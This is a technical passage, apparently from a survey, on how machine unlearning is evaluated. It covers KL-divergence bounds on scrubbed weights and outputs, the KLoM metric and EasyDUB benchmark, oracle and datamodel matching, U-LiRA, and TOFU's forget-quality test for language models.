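To see why, suppose the attacker knows the retain set and regards the forget set F as a random draw. Let U_F be the distribution of scrubbed weights for a particular F, and let Ū be the average of U_F over all possible forget sets. The information that the weights carry about F is the mutual information, I = E_F[KL(U_F‖Ū)]. Adding and subtracting log R inside the average gives

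E_F[KL(U_F‖R)] = I + KL(Ū‖R).

The last term is never negative, so the average divergence from R is at least as large as the information. By the data-processing inequality, a readout can't contain more information about F than the weights do. The derivation only works if R is the same for every F, so S₀ must not depend on the forget set.

The opposite direction, KL(R‖U), gives no such guarantee. Suppose the forget set is one person, equally likely to be any of 1,000. The scrubbed model outputs that person's name half the time and a blank otherwise, while the reference always outputs a blank. The attacker gains ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from seeing the name, and so learns 3.45 nats on average. But KL(R‖U) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it averages over the reference's outputs, which are all blank. KL(U‖R) is infinite, which is at least a valid upper bound.

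### The Forgetting Lagrangian

If the weights are bounded, adding the same noise to the original and retrained networks makes the divergence as small as one likes. It also makes both networks useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise what they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

E_U[loss on the retain set] + λ KL(U‖R).

The constant λ sets how much extra loss the operator will accept to reduce the divergence by one nat. This divergence measures what is left of the forget set, while the retain-set loss protects what the model learned from the retain set. In the EUBO, the divergence from the original posterior provides that protection instead.

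This objective still contains the distributions over all seeds. To avoid estimating them, Golatkar and colleagues prove the local forgetting bound, which compares runs that share a seed ε:

KL(U‖R) ≤ E_ε[KL(U_ε‖R_ε)].

Here U_ε and R_ε are the distributions of the two networks' weights when both use seed ε. An attacker who sees the seed as well as the weights can tell U and R apart at least as easily as one who sees only the weights. Because the seed has the same distribution in both cases, the divergence with the seed visible equals the average on the right.

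Fixing the seed makes training deterministic, so the added noise is the only randomness left. The evaluator can therefore compute each term from one original and one retrained network.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose two seeds are equally likely. Training on all the data gives a weight of 0 with the first seed and 10 with the second, while retraining gives 10 with the first and 0 with the second. Over both seeds, the two distributions are identical, so KL(U‖R) is zero, but with noise of variance 1 the paired bound is 50 nats.

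The bound is most useful when training is stable, meaning that removing a few examples hardly changes the weights a given seed produces. Golatkar and colleagues start both runs from the same pretrained network, which gives them less time to diverge, and report that this greatly improves the bound. But the bound then doesn't cover anything the network learned in pretraining, so the forget set must not overlap with the pretraining data.

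### The Gaussian formula

Suppose scrubbing moves the weights from w to h(w) and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and S₀ adds noise with the same covariance to the retrained weights w′. For a fixed seed, U is N(h(w), Σ) and R is N(w′, Σ). At a point x, the log of the ratio of their densities is

½(x − w′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − w′) − ½(x − h(w))ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − h(w)).

Now average over x drawn from U, which means writing x as h(w) plus noise. The terms that are quadratic in the noise cancel and the linear ones average to zero, leaving

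KL(U_ε‖R_ε) = ½(h(w) − w′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h(w) − w′).

This is half the squared distance between the scrubbed and retrained weights, measured in units of the noise.

For example, take a single weight that equals 1.0 after training on everything and 0.8 after retraining, and suppose the loss on the retain set is 5(w − 0.8)². Noise with standard deviation σ then adds 5σ² to the expected loss:

| Weight before noise | Noise σ | KL in nats | Loss added by the noise |
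|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Doubling the noise divides the divergence by four and multiplies the added loss by four. Moving the weight halfway to its retrained value also divides the divergence by four, without extra noise. A good method should therefore move the weights as close to w′ as it can and use noise only for the remaining error. The noise should be larger for weights that hardly affect the retain-set loss.

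If the loss is quadratic and training has converged, one Newton step moves the weights exactly to w′. This step subtracts the gradient of the retain-set loss divided by its curvature. In the ten-point example with squared-error loss, the estimate starts at 1.0, where the gradient from the eight remaining points is 4 and the curvature is 8. Subtracting 4/8 from 1.0 gives the retrained estimate of 0.5. An operator who has discarded the retain set can still take this step if they stored the curvature for all the data. The total gradient is zero at the minimum, so the retain set's gradient is minus the forget set's, and the retain set's curvature is the total curvature minus the forget set's.

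For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues found their curvature approximation too crude for a Newton step but good enough for choosing the noise. Their Fisher method therefore skips the step and only adds noise to the weights. It uses squared gradients to estimate how sensitive the retain-set loss is to each weight. Their variational method instead searches for the largest noise that keeps this loss low.

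### Results in small models

The approach was first tested on logistic regression, which has few enough weights to estimate both distributions directly. The forget set was one of the two clusters of points that made up a class. Each distribution was estimated from training runs with 100 seeds. Training stopped before convergence, so the test used a version of the Newton step that accounts for training time. After scrubbing, the two distributions overlapped almost completely, with less than 1 nat between them. But a yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 nats, so a limit of 1 nat alone would not rule out an attacker learning one.

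They then tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten celebrities. These are the results of the Fisher method:

| Forget set | Test error, retrained | Test error, scrubbed | Retain-set error, scrubbed | Bound, thousand nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Lacuna-10 images | 10.3% | 14.5% | 4.8% | 3.3 |
| One Lacuna-10 class | 18.4% | 21.0% | 3.3% | 13.2 |
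| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 33.4 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 21.1% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 458.1 |

The original and retrained networks made no errors on the retain set, so scrubbing caused the errors in the fourth column. Allowing more noise would have lowered the bounds but raised these errors, so the bound means little without the accuracy.

### How to read a bound of thousands of nats

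The smallest bound, 3,300 nats, is about 600 bytes, or six bytes per forgotten image. A photograph of this size takes about 3,000 bytes uncompressed and usually hundreds when compressed. Taken at face value, the bound rules out reconstructing the hundred images in detail, but not finding out which images were in the training set, since a hundred yes-or-no answers contain at most 69 nats.

Golatkar and colleagues' figures are best read as estimates of a bound. The information bound is an average over random forget sets, and the local forgetting bound is an average over seeds, but they measured particular forget sets and computed each bound from a single seed. Their table gives means over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 172,000 nats for the CIFAR-10 class.

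A large bound doesn't show that a lot of information remains, because small differences add up over many weights. If a million weights each miss their retrained values by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the total is 5,000 nats. Golatkar and colleagues also calculate the noise separately for the original and retrained networks, so the two covariances differ and the full Gaussian formula has extra terms. If the variances differ by 10% on each of a million weights, these terms add about 2,300 nats even when the weights match exactly.

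Pairing seeds can also inflate the bound. For forgetting 100 images, the bound in nats was ten times as large on CIFAR-10 as on Lacuna-10, possibly because CIFAR-10 has about twelve times as many training images, so the paired runs made more updates and had more time to diverge.

A method with a smaller bound can also behave less like the retrained model. For 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the variational method had a smaller bound than the Fisher method, 21,600 nats against 33,400. But it misclassified only 6.3% of those images, compared with 23.3% for the Fisher method and 19.3% for retraining, so the Fisher method's error rate was closer to that of retraining.

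The bound is also hard to compare with doing nothing. Without noise, the original network is infinitely far from the retrained one, and so is any network produced by fine-tuning or gradient ascent. Golatkar and colleagues report no bound for such methods. They also apply the same scrubbing procedure to the retrained network, so R is a noisy version of it. A low bound shows that the two noisy networks are hard to tell apart, but not that the scrubbed network works as well as an ordinary retrained one.

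An individual readout can reveal a remaining difference from the retrained network, but it cannot show that all differences are gone. When the forget set was a whole class, networks unlearned by raising the loss on it or by training on random labels had error rates close to the retrained network's. But they relearned the class quickly, which suggests that their weights still held information about it. Networks scrubbed with noise took longer to relearn it, closer to the time taken by a network that had never seen the class.

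### Moving the bound to the outputs

The bound on the weights covers an attacker who has every weight, knows the training procedure and can compute anything. Many attackers can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. For them, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) applies the same argument to the network's activations, the numbers its final layer produces.

If the noise is small, the network is roughly linear in its weights near the scrubbed values. Gaussian noise with covariance Σ in the weights then becomes Gaussian noise with covariance JΣJᵀ in the activations, where J contains the gradients of the activations with respect to the weights. When this covariance is the same for both networks, the divergence for a fixed seed is

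½ Δfᵀ(JΣJᵀ)⁻¹Δf,

where Δf is the difference between their activations before noise. (The paper leaves out the factor of one half, and its main text has the wrong sign on a term for unequal covariances, which the appendix corrects.)

This bound is usually much smaller, partly because a few queries return far fewer numbers than there are weights. The weights of a large network can also change in many ways without changing its outputs.

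Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the scrubbed weights differ from the retrained ones by 0.5 and −0.4. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight, the divergence between the weights is 20.5 nats. For the input (1, 1), the two differences nearly cancel, so one query reveals at most 0.25 nats. For the input (1, −1), they add up, and one query can reveal up to 20.25 nats. Together the two queries account for all 20.5 nats, so a low bound on one set of inputs does not limit what a different set can reveal.

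Golatkar and colleagues warn about another kind of query, for which the retrained network's gradients are small. The noise then barely changes the activations, so even a small difference between activations can produce a large divergence. If two activations differ by 0.1, the divergence can be at most about 0.25 nats when the noise in the activations has a standard deviation of 0.14, but up to 50 nats when the standard deviation is 0.01.

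The paper also introduces a better way to move the weights before adding noise. This method treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the pretrained values and solves for the difference between training with and without the forget set. The scrubbed weights end up closer to the retrained ones, so it needs less noise than the Fisher method.

The experiments used 500 training images from five classes, with 25 images from one class as the forget set, and three runs each. At the same test error, the bound for one query was orders of magnitude smaller than the bound for the weights. Queries with forgotten images revealed more than queries with retained or test images. The accuracy of a membership inference attack against the new method was within the range for retrained networks. Against the Fisher method, it could fall below that range, a sign of excessive forgetting.

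These conditions favoured the method. The networks were pretrained, and a penalty during fine-tuning pulled their weights back towards the pretrained values, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. The calculation also needs a square matrix with one row for each combination of retained image and class. For all of CIFAR-10, that is about 250 billion entries, or a terabyte of memory if stored directly. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to production use.

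They also leave open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could recover everything in the weights. If so, the smaller bound would protect only models whose operators limit queries. The smaller bound offers no protection once an operator publishes the weights.

### Comparing histograms of weights

Vahedifar and colleagues use a much simpler measure. They sort all the weights of the unlearned network into bins by value, sort those of a retrained network into the same bins, and compute the KL divergence from the first histogram to the second. This requires only one network of each kind and no added noise.

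The paper calls this measure "parameter-distribution" divergence, but it does not measure the parameter gap. The parameter gap compares probabilities of whole networks, while a histogram only counts how many weights in one network have each value, without recording where those weights are. For example, if a model outputs 2x₁ − x₂, swapping its two weights makes it output −x₁ + 2x₂. The histograms are identical, so their divergence is zero, but for the input (1, 0) the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs −1. Vahedifar and colleagues note that the measure does not establish that two networks have the same weights or behave the same way.

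The measure can also miss changes to the few weights that matter most for the forget set. In one set of continual-learning experiments, only 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly for the forget set. If that share of a network's weights moved between two bins that each held 10% of the total, the divergence would be about 0.000004 nats.

The divergence between the weight histograms can also be large even when unlearning has succeeded. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling all the weights into a unit, including its bias, and halving all the weights out of it changes the histogram but leaves the network computing exactly the same function. If some of the new values fall in a bin that is empty for the retrained network, the divergence is infinite.

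## How is the gap measured on a classifier's predictions?

A classifier may have millions of weights, but its output for one image is a short list of probabilities, so researchers can compare outputs without adding noise to the weights. Some take one unlearned and one retrained network and average the divergence between their class probabilities over a set of images. Others train many networks of each kind and compare how the outputs vary on each image.

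### One network of each kind

Citalamangalam Kumaran et al. and Cheng et al. both measure the KL divergence between one unlearned network and one retrained network, but in opposite directions and on different sets of images. This score needs only one retrained network and accounts for every class.

The divergence can also be hard to interpret. The lowest score that Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues obtained was 0.380 nats, but a version of their method that scored 0.395 came closer to the retrained network's accuracy on the forget, retain and test images. They report no divergence for the original network or for a second retrained one, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.015 matters. They also trained the original network for 50 epochs and the retrained one for only 35, which may explain part of the gap.

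Even with identical training, differences between seeds can make the pairwise score misleading. Suppose a two-class classifier is very sensitive to its seed on one image. Half of the retrained networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other half give it 0.1. Now compare two unlearning methods:

| Unlearned networks | KL between average predictions | Average pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|
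| Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| All give 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |

The method in the first row reproduces retraining exactly, but half of the time the evaluator pairs a 0.9 network with a 0.1 network, which gives a divergence of 1.76 nats. The second method never produces a network like any of the retrained ones, yet it gets the better pairwise score because its predictions lie between the two groups. If the predictions are averaged before they are compared, both methods score zero, so telling them apart requires comparing the spread of their predictions.

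*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) uses the pairwise formula for a different purpose. It measures the divergence of a candidate model from the original, KL(U‖O), on slightly noisy copies of the forget set. The researchers found that unlearned models stay much closer to the original than a control model does, so someone who has the original can often recognise a model that has been through unlearning. But this closeness does not prove that the forget set still influences the unlearned model. That model starts from the original's weights, so it may also share quirks that came from the original's seed.

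### KL divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues compare the spread directly with KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. EasyDUB, a public benchmark for this score, defines the margin as the network's raw output for the correct class, minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its other raw outputs. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct class, this works out at

margin = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

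A margin of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2.2 means 0.9, and a margin of 6.9 means 0.999. Margins distinguish very confident predictions whose probabilities are almost the same.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train 100 networks on the retain set. (Another "safe" reference could replace them.)
2. Train 100 networks on all the data, and unlearn the forget set from each.
3. Choose an image and compute its margin under all 200 networks.
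4. Clip the margins to the range from −100 to 100, and sort each group of 100 into 20 bins to get two histograms.
5. Where a bin is empty in one histogram but not in the other, replace the zero with a probability of 10⁻⁵.
6. Compute KL(R‖U) between the histograms.

The evaluator repeats steps 3 to 6 for images from the forget, retain and validation sets, and reports the 95th percentile for each set. The 95th percentile shows how a method does on its harder images, which an average can hide. For a forget set of ten images, it depends almost entirely on the worst one or two.

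In the two-class example, the retrained margins are 2.2 and −2.2 in equal numbers. With a bin edge at zero, they fill two bins equally, while the networks that all answer 0.5 fill only one. KLoM gives those networks

0.5 ln(0.5/1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/10⁻⁵) = −0.35 + 5.41 = 5.06 nats.

The method that reproduced retraining scores close to zero.

### What the floor and the direction do

The replacement in step 5 keeps the score finite and also sets its maximum. If all the retrained networks fall in one bin and no unlearned network does, the score is ln(1/10⁻⁵), or 11.5 nats. This is why Georgiev and colleagues report a cap of around 12. A different replacement value would change the cap. Once the histograms no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the score.

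A few stray networks can also raise the divergence noticeably. If one retrained network in 100 falls in a bin that contains no unlearned networks, that bin adds 0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻⁵), or 0.07 nats. The other 99 reduce the total slightly, to 0.06 nats.

Because KLoM uses KL(R‖U), a stray unlearned network costs much less:

| What differs between the two groups of 100 | KLoM |
|---|---|
| 10 retrained networks fall in a bin that no unlearned network reaches | 0.83 |
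| 10 unlearned networks fall in a bin that no retrained network reaches | 0.11 |

Suppose unlearning fails completely in one run out of ten, and those networks keep the very large margins they had before unlearning. If no retrained network has such margins, each forgotten image scores only 0.11 nats. A score that low would not alert an operator who released one of the failed networks. KL(U‖R), computed from the same histograms, would be 0.83 nats.

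### Wide bins

If the 20 bins divide the range from −100 to 100 equally, each is 10 units wide, and the bin from 0 to 10 contains every probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. If all the retrained networks give an image's correct class a probability of 0.73 and all the unlearned ones give it 0.9999, the score is zero, although the unlearned networks may still contain information about the image. But if the retrained networks give 0.51 and the unlearned ones 0.49, the score is the maximum, 11.5 nats.

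Real margins vary from seed to seed, so a shift usually moves some networks across a bin edge. A test on many images will also include some whose margins are near an edge. Even so, the score for any one image is a poor measure of how far its predictions have moved. Narrower bins would detect smaller shifts, but each bin would hold fewer networks and more would be empty by chance.

The number of networks has a large effect for the same reason. Suppose unlearning is perfect, and on every image 95% of the networks of either kind fall in one bin and 5% in the next. The true divergence is zero. With the 10⁻⁵ floor, the 95th percentile over many such images would be:

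| Networks of each kind | 95th percentile of KLoM |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

With 50 networks of each kind, about 7% of the images have at least one retrained network in the rarer bin but no unlearned network, so the 95th percentile falls on one of these images. With 80 of each kind, fewer than 2% of the images are like this. This may be why Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found the distributions stable only with more than 80 networks.

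Tang and Khanna used ten networks of each kind and ten bins, and reported mean scores between 0.015 and 0.246 on CIFAR-100. If they kept the same floor, one retrained network in a bin that no unlearned network reaches adds 0.83 nats to the score. In the example above, perfect unlearning would have a mean score of about 0.29 with ten networks. If a third of the images behaved like that and the rest stayed in one bin, chance alone would give a mean of about 0.10, the value Tang and Khanna report for networks trained and unlearned with ordinary SGD.

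The comparison between algorithms is more informative than the scores themselves. On the retain set, unlearning with SAM gave a lower mean than unlearning with SGD in all six comparisons, by 43% to 62%. On the forget set that the networks had memorised least, the means were all below 0.03, compared with around 0.1 on test images. Nearly every network classifies those forgotten images correctly whether or not it was trained on them, so the margins probably fall in the same bin.

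KLoM also misses two kinds of difference between networks, whatever bins are used. First, the margin depends only on the probability of the correct class, so a network that mistakes a bird for a cat can have the same margin as one that mistakes it for a truck. Second, KLoM treats each image separately, so it misses correlations between images. Suppose every retrained network gets either both of two images right or both wrong, while every unlearned network gets exactly one right. The histograms can match on both images, even though querying a network on both would show whether it was retrained or unlearned.

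### The missing-targets problem

Methods such as gradient ascent and SCRUB can match a retrained model only if they raise the loss on each forgotten image to the right level. That level is unknown, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing-targets problem.

Unlearning should hardly raise the loss on some examples in the forget set. In a blog post on their method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine removing the Harry Potter books from a language model's training data. A sentence in which someone makes telephone calls and shouts could come from many other novels, so a model that was never trained on Harry Potter might predict it well. The loss on some retained examples should go up, because training on the forget set had improved the model's predictions on them.

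Where the loss on an example should rise, it should stop at the value that a retrained model would have. Nothing in gradient ascent stops the loss there. Examples also reach their targets at different times, as in the earlier experiment with SCRUB, so early stopping can't fix all of them.

Ordinary descent on the retain set avoids overshooting, but it tends to leave the network's predictions on the forget set as they were. The original network already fits the retained images, so further training on them changes it little. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, this method scored very well on retained and validation images but left predictions on the forget set relatively unchanged.

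### Oracle matching

Georgiev and colleagues tested whether the missing targets are the obstacle by supplying them. They call a network retrained without the forget set an oracle. In oracle matching, the original network trains on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, and each step reduces the squared difference between its raw outputs and the oracle's. Once the outputs match, training no longer changes them.

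They tested this with ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10, and with ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 broad classes of living things. For CIFAR-10, they used the nine forget sets that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues later adopted. Three were random, and six contained related images, such as dogs that all face the same way. The paper gives the size of the largest random set as both 500 and 1,000. For Living-17, one forget set had 500 random images, and each of two others had 200 images from a single original ImageNet class within one of the broad classes.

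Oracle matching produced predictions close to those of the retrained networks on forgotten, retained and validation images, using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of that compute to do as well on the forget set. For oracle matching, a sample of the retain set equal to about 4% of the data was enough to match the retrained networks' predictions closely on most retained images outside the sample.

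Gradient ascent and SCRUB did much worse, and as mentioned earlier, methods of this kind often did worse than the original model with no unlearning. The comparison favored these methods, because the researchers tuned them separately for each forget set but fixed most of the settings for their own methods after an initial search.

SCRUB was also harder to tune. On the forget set of 100 related images, the researchers looked for learning rates that kept the 85th percentile of KLoM below 6 on all three groups of images. The suitable rates for SCRUB spanned less than a factor of ten, a much narrower range than for oracle matching. A limit of 6 is lenient, because an image can score 6 when 58 of the 100 retrained networks fall in a bin that no unlearned network reaches.

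A linear model shows why the training has to include the forgotten examples. Georgiev and colleagues fitted 100 examples with 400 features each by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared error, and then removed five examples. The 95 retained examples constrain the weights in at most 95 directions, which contained less than 0.01% of the correct change. Matching the oracle on retained examples alone therefore made almost no progress, while matching it on all the examples converged quickly. Descent-ascent approached the right answer at first and then moved away.

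Ordinary descent on the retain set reaches the right answer here because the penalty shrinks the weights in the directions that the retained examples don't constrain. Its speed depends on λ. A forgotten example has a squared length of about 400, and about 76% of that lies in these unconstrained directions, so matching pulls on the error there with a strength of roughly 300. With λ = 4, the penalty's pull was far weaker than this, and matching was much faster. With λ = 400, the penalty's pull was a little stronger, and ordinary descent was slightly faster when every step used all the data. With small random batches, matching was faster at both values of λ.

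### Datamodel matching

Oracle matching is useful only as an experiment, because anyone who has the oracle can use it instead of unlearning. Datamodel matching replaces the oracle's outputs with the predictions described earlier, which Georgiev and colleagues calculate from the estimated effects of individual training examples.

On both datasets, datamodel matching did nearly as well as oracle matching and better than all the earlier gradient-based methods. It was least accurate on a small share of retained images. The researchers suspect that the updates reverse some of the original network's overfitting to them.

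The effects of one image on another mattered when the forget set contained related images. Knowing only how much each image affects the network's output on that same image was enough for random forget sets, but it worked noticeably worse for related images, because similar images support one another's predictions.

The reported compute excludes the compute needed to estimate the effects. The main results used 20,000 networks, each trained on half of the data, or roughly 10,000 full training runs. Even if later deletions needed no compute, an operator would have to handle about 10,000 requests before this used less compute than retraining for each one. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the figure to about 500 requests. A faster estimator called TRAK used about a thousandth of the compute of the main version and scored worse,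 but still better than the earlier methods. After many deletions, the network may also have changed so much that the operator has to estimate the effects again.

The forget-set score is not enough by itself, as a table of accuracies shows. For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the lowest 99th percentile of KLoM on the forget set. On one set of 500 related images, this choice left gradient ascent with an accuracy of 10.92%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while the retrained networks reached 88.46%. KLoM on validation images would have been high, which would have revealed the damage.

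The same table shows that datamodel matching does not reproduce retraining exactly. On all nine forget sets, its networks were between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the retrained ones. An operator would welcome the higher accuracy, but it is still a difference from the reference.

### A test based on membership inference

Before KLoM, the strictest evaluation for classifiers was U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from a membership inference attack. Georgiev and colleagues describe an efficient version and ran it alongside their own score:

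1. Train 50 networks, each on a random half of the data.
2. From each network, unlearn 40 random forget sets separately, which gives 2,000 unlearned networks.
3. Set some of these aside as targets, and let the attacker study the rest.
4. For a given image, the attacker fits one Gaussian to the margins of networks that unlearned it and another to the margins of networks that never trained on it.
5. The attacker sees a target's margin on the image and guesses which of the two groups the target belongs to.

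If the attacker is right half the time, it cannot distinguish unlearned images from images the network never saw, and the method passes.

A useless network can also pass the attacker's test. Suppose unlearning always produces a network that gives each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a probability of 0.1. Its margin is −2.2 on every image, whether or not it trained on that image, so the attacker can only guess. KLoM detects this failure because the retrained networks classify most images correctly. On images where all their margins are above zero, the KLoM score is close to its maximum.

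Georgiev and colleagues use a margin that is always 7 to illustrate the problem. With bins 10 units wide, KLoM would miss it on any image where all the retrained margins lie between 0 and 10. The problem with U-LiRA also occurs in practice. When they set the learning rate of gradient ascent too high, they got an almost perfect U-LiRA result from networks whose validation accuracy had fallen by about 20%. A U-LiRA result should therefore be reported with the network's accuracy.

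KLoM also needs only about 100 unlearning runs instead of about 2,000, scores each image separately, and works for forget sets of related images as well as random ones. It doesn't assume that margins are Gaussian, which Georgiev and colleagues found reasonable but imperfect.

U-LiRA's use of Gaussians does let it avoid bins, with their arbitrary edges and the floor for empty ones. It also attacks one network at a time and then averages the results, whereas KLoM describes only the whole collection. An operator releases a single network, so that is the one an attacker sees. In the earlier example where one run in ten fails completely, U-LiRA's separate results for each network could show which ones had failed.

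### A public benchmark

KLoM takes a lot of compute, mainly to train networks before any unlearning. An evaluator needs 100 original networks and 100 retrained ones for one forget set, and 1,100 training runs in total for ten forget sets.

EasyDUB provides these networks ready-made for CIFAR-10. It contains 200 ResNet-9 networks trained on all the data, and another 200 retrained for each of ten forget sets. Nine of the sets follow the design of Georgiev and colleagues. The tenth consists of the 100 images most similar to a picture of a cassowary according to CLIP, a model that represents images by their content. EasyDUB also includes the networks' raw outputs and margins. The accompanying code, RoyRin's *Easy Data-Unlearning-Benchmark (EasyDUB)*, downloads the data an experiment needs and runs the evaluation.

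Someone testing a new method then only has to run the unlearning. If each run takes 5% of the compute of retraining, 100 runs take the same compute as five training runs. Without the benchmark, the same test on one forget set would take the compute of 205 training runs.

The 200 retrained networks are twice as many as KLoM requires, so an evaluator can split them into two groups of 100 and score one against the other. This gives the retrain-to-retrain distance for every image without further training. Scoring the original networks against either group gives the no-unlearning baseline. Because the benchmark stores the margins, anyone can also repeat the calculation with narrower bins, a different floor or KL(U‖R), and check whether the ranking of methods changes.

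The savings apply only to this architecture, training recipe and collection of forget sets. A method that changes how the original network is trained, such as SISA, needs its own original networks and may also need its own retrained ones for a fair comparison.

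## How is the comparison made for language models?

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the text. U and R are therefore distributions over whole texts, and there are too many possible texts to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of ten tokens.

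### From next tokens to whole texts

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the divergence for a given prompt splits into one part for each position:

KL(U‖R) = E_U[ Σ_t KL( U(next token | y_<t) ‖ R(next token | y_<t) ) ].

Here y is a text written by U, and y_<t is the part of it before position t.

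Suppose a question asks which genre a forgotten author wrote in, and both models always answer in two words:

| | Retrained R | Unlearned U |
|---|---|---|
| First word "historical" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| First word "science" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "fiction" after "historical" (otherwise "romance") | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "fiction" after "science" (otherwise "writing") | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The models disagree about the first word, and about the second word only after "science". The two divergences are

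KL(U‖R) = 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.419 nats

KL(R‖U) = 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.695 nats.

The disagreement after "science" has a weight of 0.1 when U writes the text and 0.5 when R does.

For real models, the divergence has to be estimated by sampling. The simplest estimate is the average of ln(U(y)/R(y)) over texts drawn from U. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative. In the example, a draw of "science fiction" contributes ln(0.05/0.45), or −2.20 nats. Amini et al. instead compute the full next-token divergence at every position of each sampled text and add these up, as in the formula above. Their estimate has the same average, is never negative, and needs no extra computation because the models already produce all the next-token probabilities.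 With one sampled text, its standard deviation in the example is 0.15 nats, compared with 0.61 for the simplest estimate.

The total divergence also grows with the length of the text. A gap of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over a ten-token answer and 10 nats over a 500-token article, so a total can't be compared with a per-token average.

It takes less compute to give both models the same fixed text and calculate the next-token divergences along it. This gives 0.368 nats on "historical fiction" and 0.879 on "science fiction", while the true divergence, averaged over everything U might write, is 0.419. The problem is worse for a forget set, which usually contains one answer per question. A retrained model would rarely write that answer, and a model that has unlearned it may not write it either, so the score can depend mostly on text that neither model produces. For example, *Unilogit*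 (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) averages the KL divergence between unlearned and retrained models over 100 forget samples from MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles. This is useful for comparing the models on those articles, but they are a tiny part of the distribution over texts.

### A reference that shares its pretraining

Pretraining a large model again for an evaluation is rarely affordable, so researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on the forget and retain sets to get O, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on the retain set alone to get R. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls the second run "retraining" and uses the same hyperparameters for both.

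As with the ImageNet classifiers that started from pretrained weights, this reference is clean only if the pretraining data did not include the forget set. Benchmarks ensure this by using invented facts. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. The standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

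When GPT-4 invented 50 authors in a trial, it put most of their birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used words like "tides" and "shadows" in their book titles. A pretrained model might guess such patterns without seeing the data, so Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance.

This clean reference comes with a narrower test. The model learned the facts to be forgotten in five passes over a small dataset at the end of training. Facts learned in pretraining may come from many documents, so success on TOFU does not show that a method can remove them.

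### TOFU's forget quality

Maini and colleagues do not compute a divergence. For each question in the forget set, they calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length).

The average is taken over five wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote in the same format, and the exponent corrects for the number of tokens. If the wrong answers have an average per-token probability of 0.3 and the paraphrased correct answer has 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording.

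Each model now has one number per question. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these numbers for the unlearned model and the retain-only model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of numbers came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two sets.

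The test needs only one unlearned model and one retain-only model. The 2023 unlearning competition required more than 500 copies, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for language models. They also wanted to avoid comparing raw probabilities, because these can differ between two retain-only models trained from different seeds.

The p-value depends on the number of questions, so it is not a distance. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.4 with the 40 questions of the 1% task and about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of the 10% task. The test also pools the questions, so it cannot detect a difference between two models that have the same ratios on a pair of questions but in opposite order. Evidently, it can fail to distinguish different models. In one of Maini and colleagues' own checks, Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5,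 both fine-tuned on the same retain set, got a p-value of 0.90 on that set.

None of the four methods tested had a forget quality above 0.01 on the 1% task with Llama-2-7B. Forget quality is still used in *TULIP* (2026), which computes it on TOFU and on a set of invented sales contracts.

### FADE

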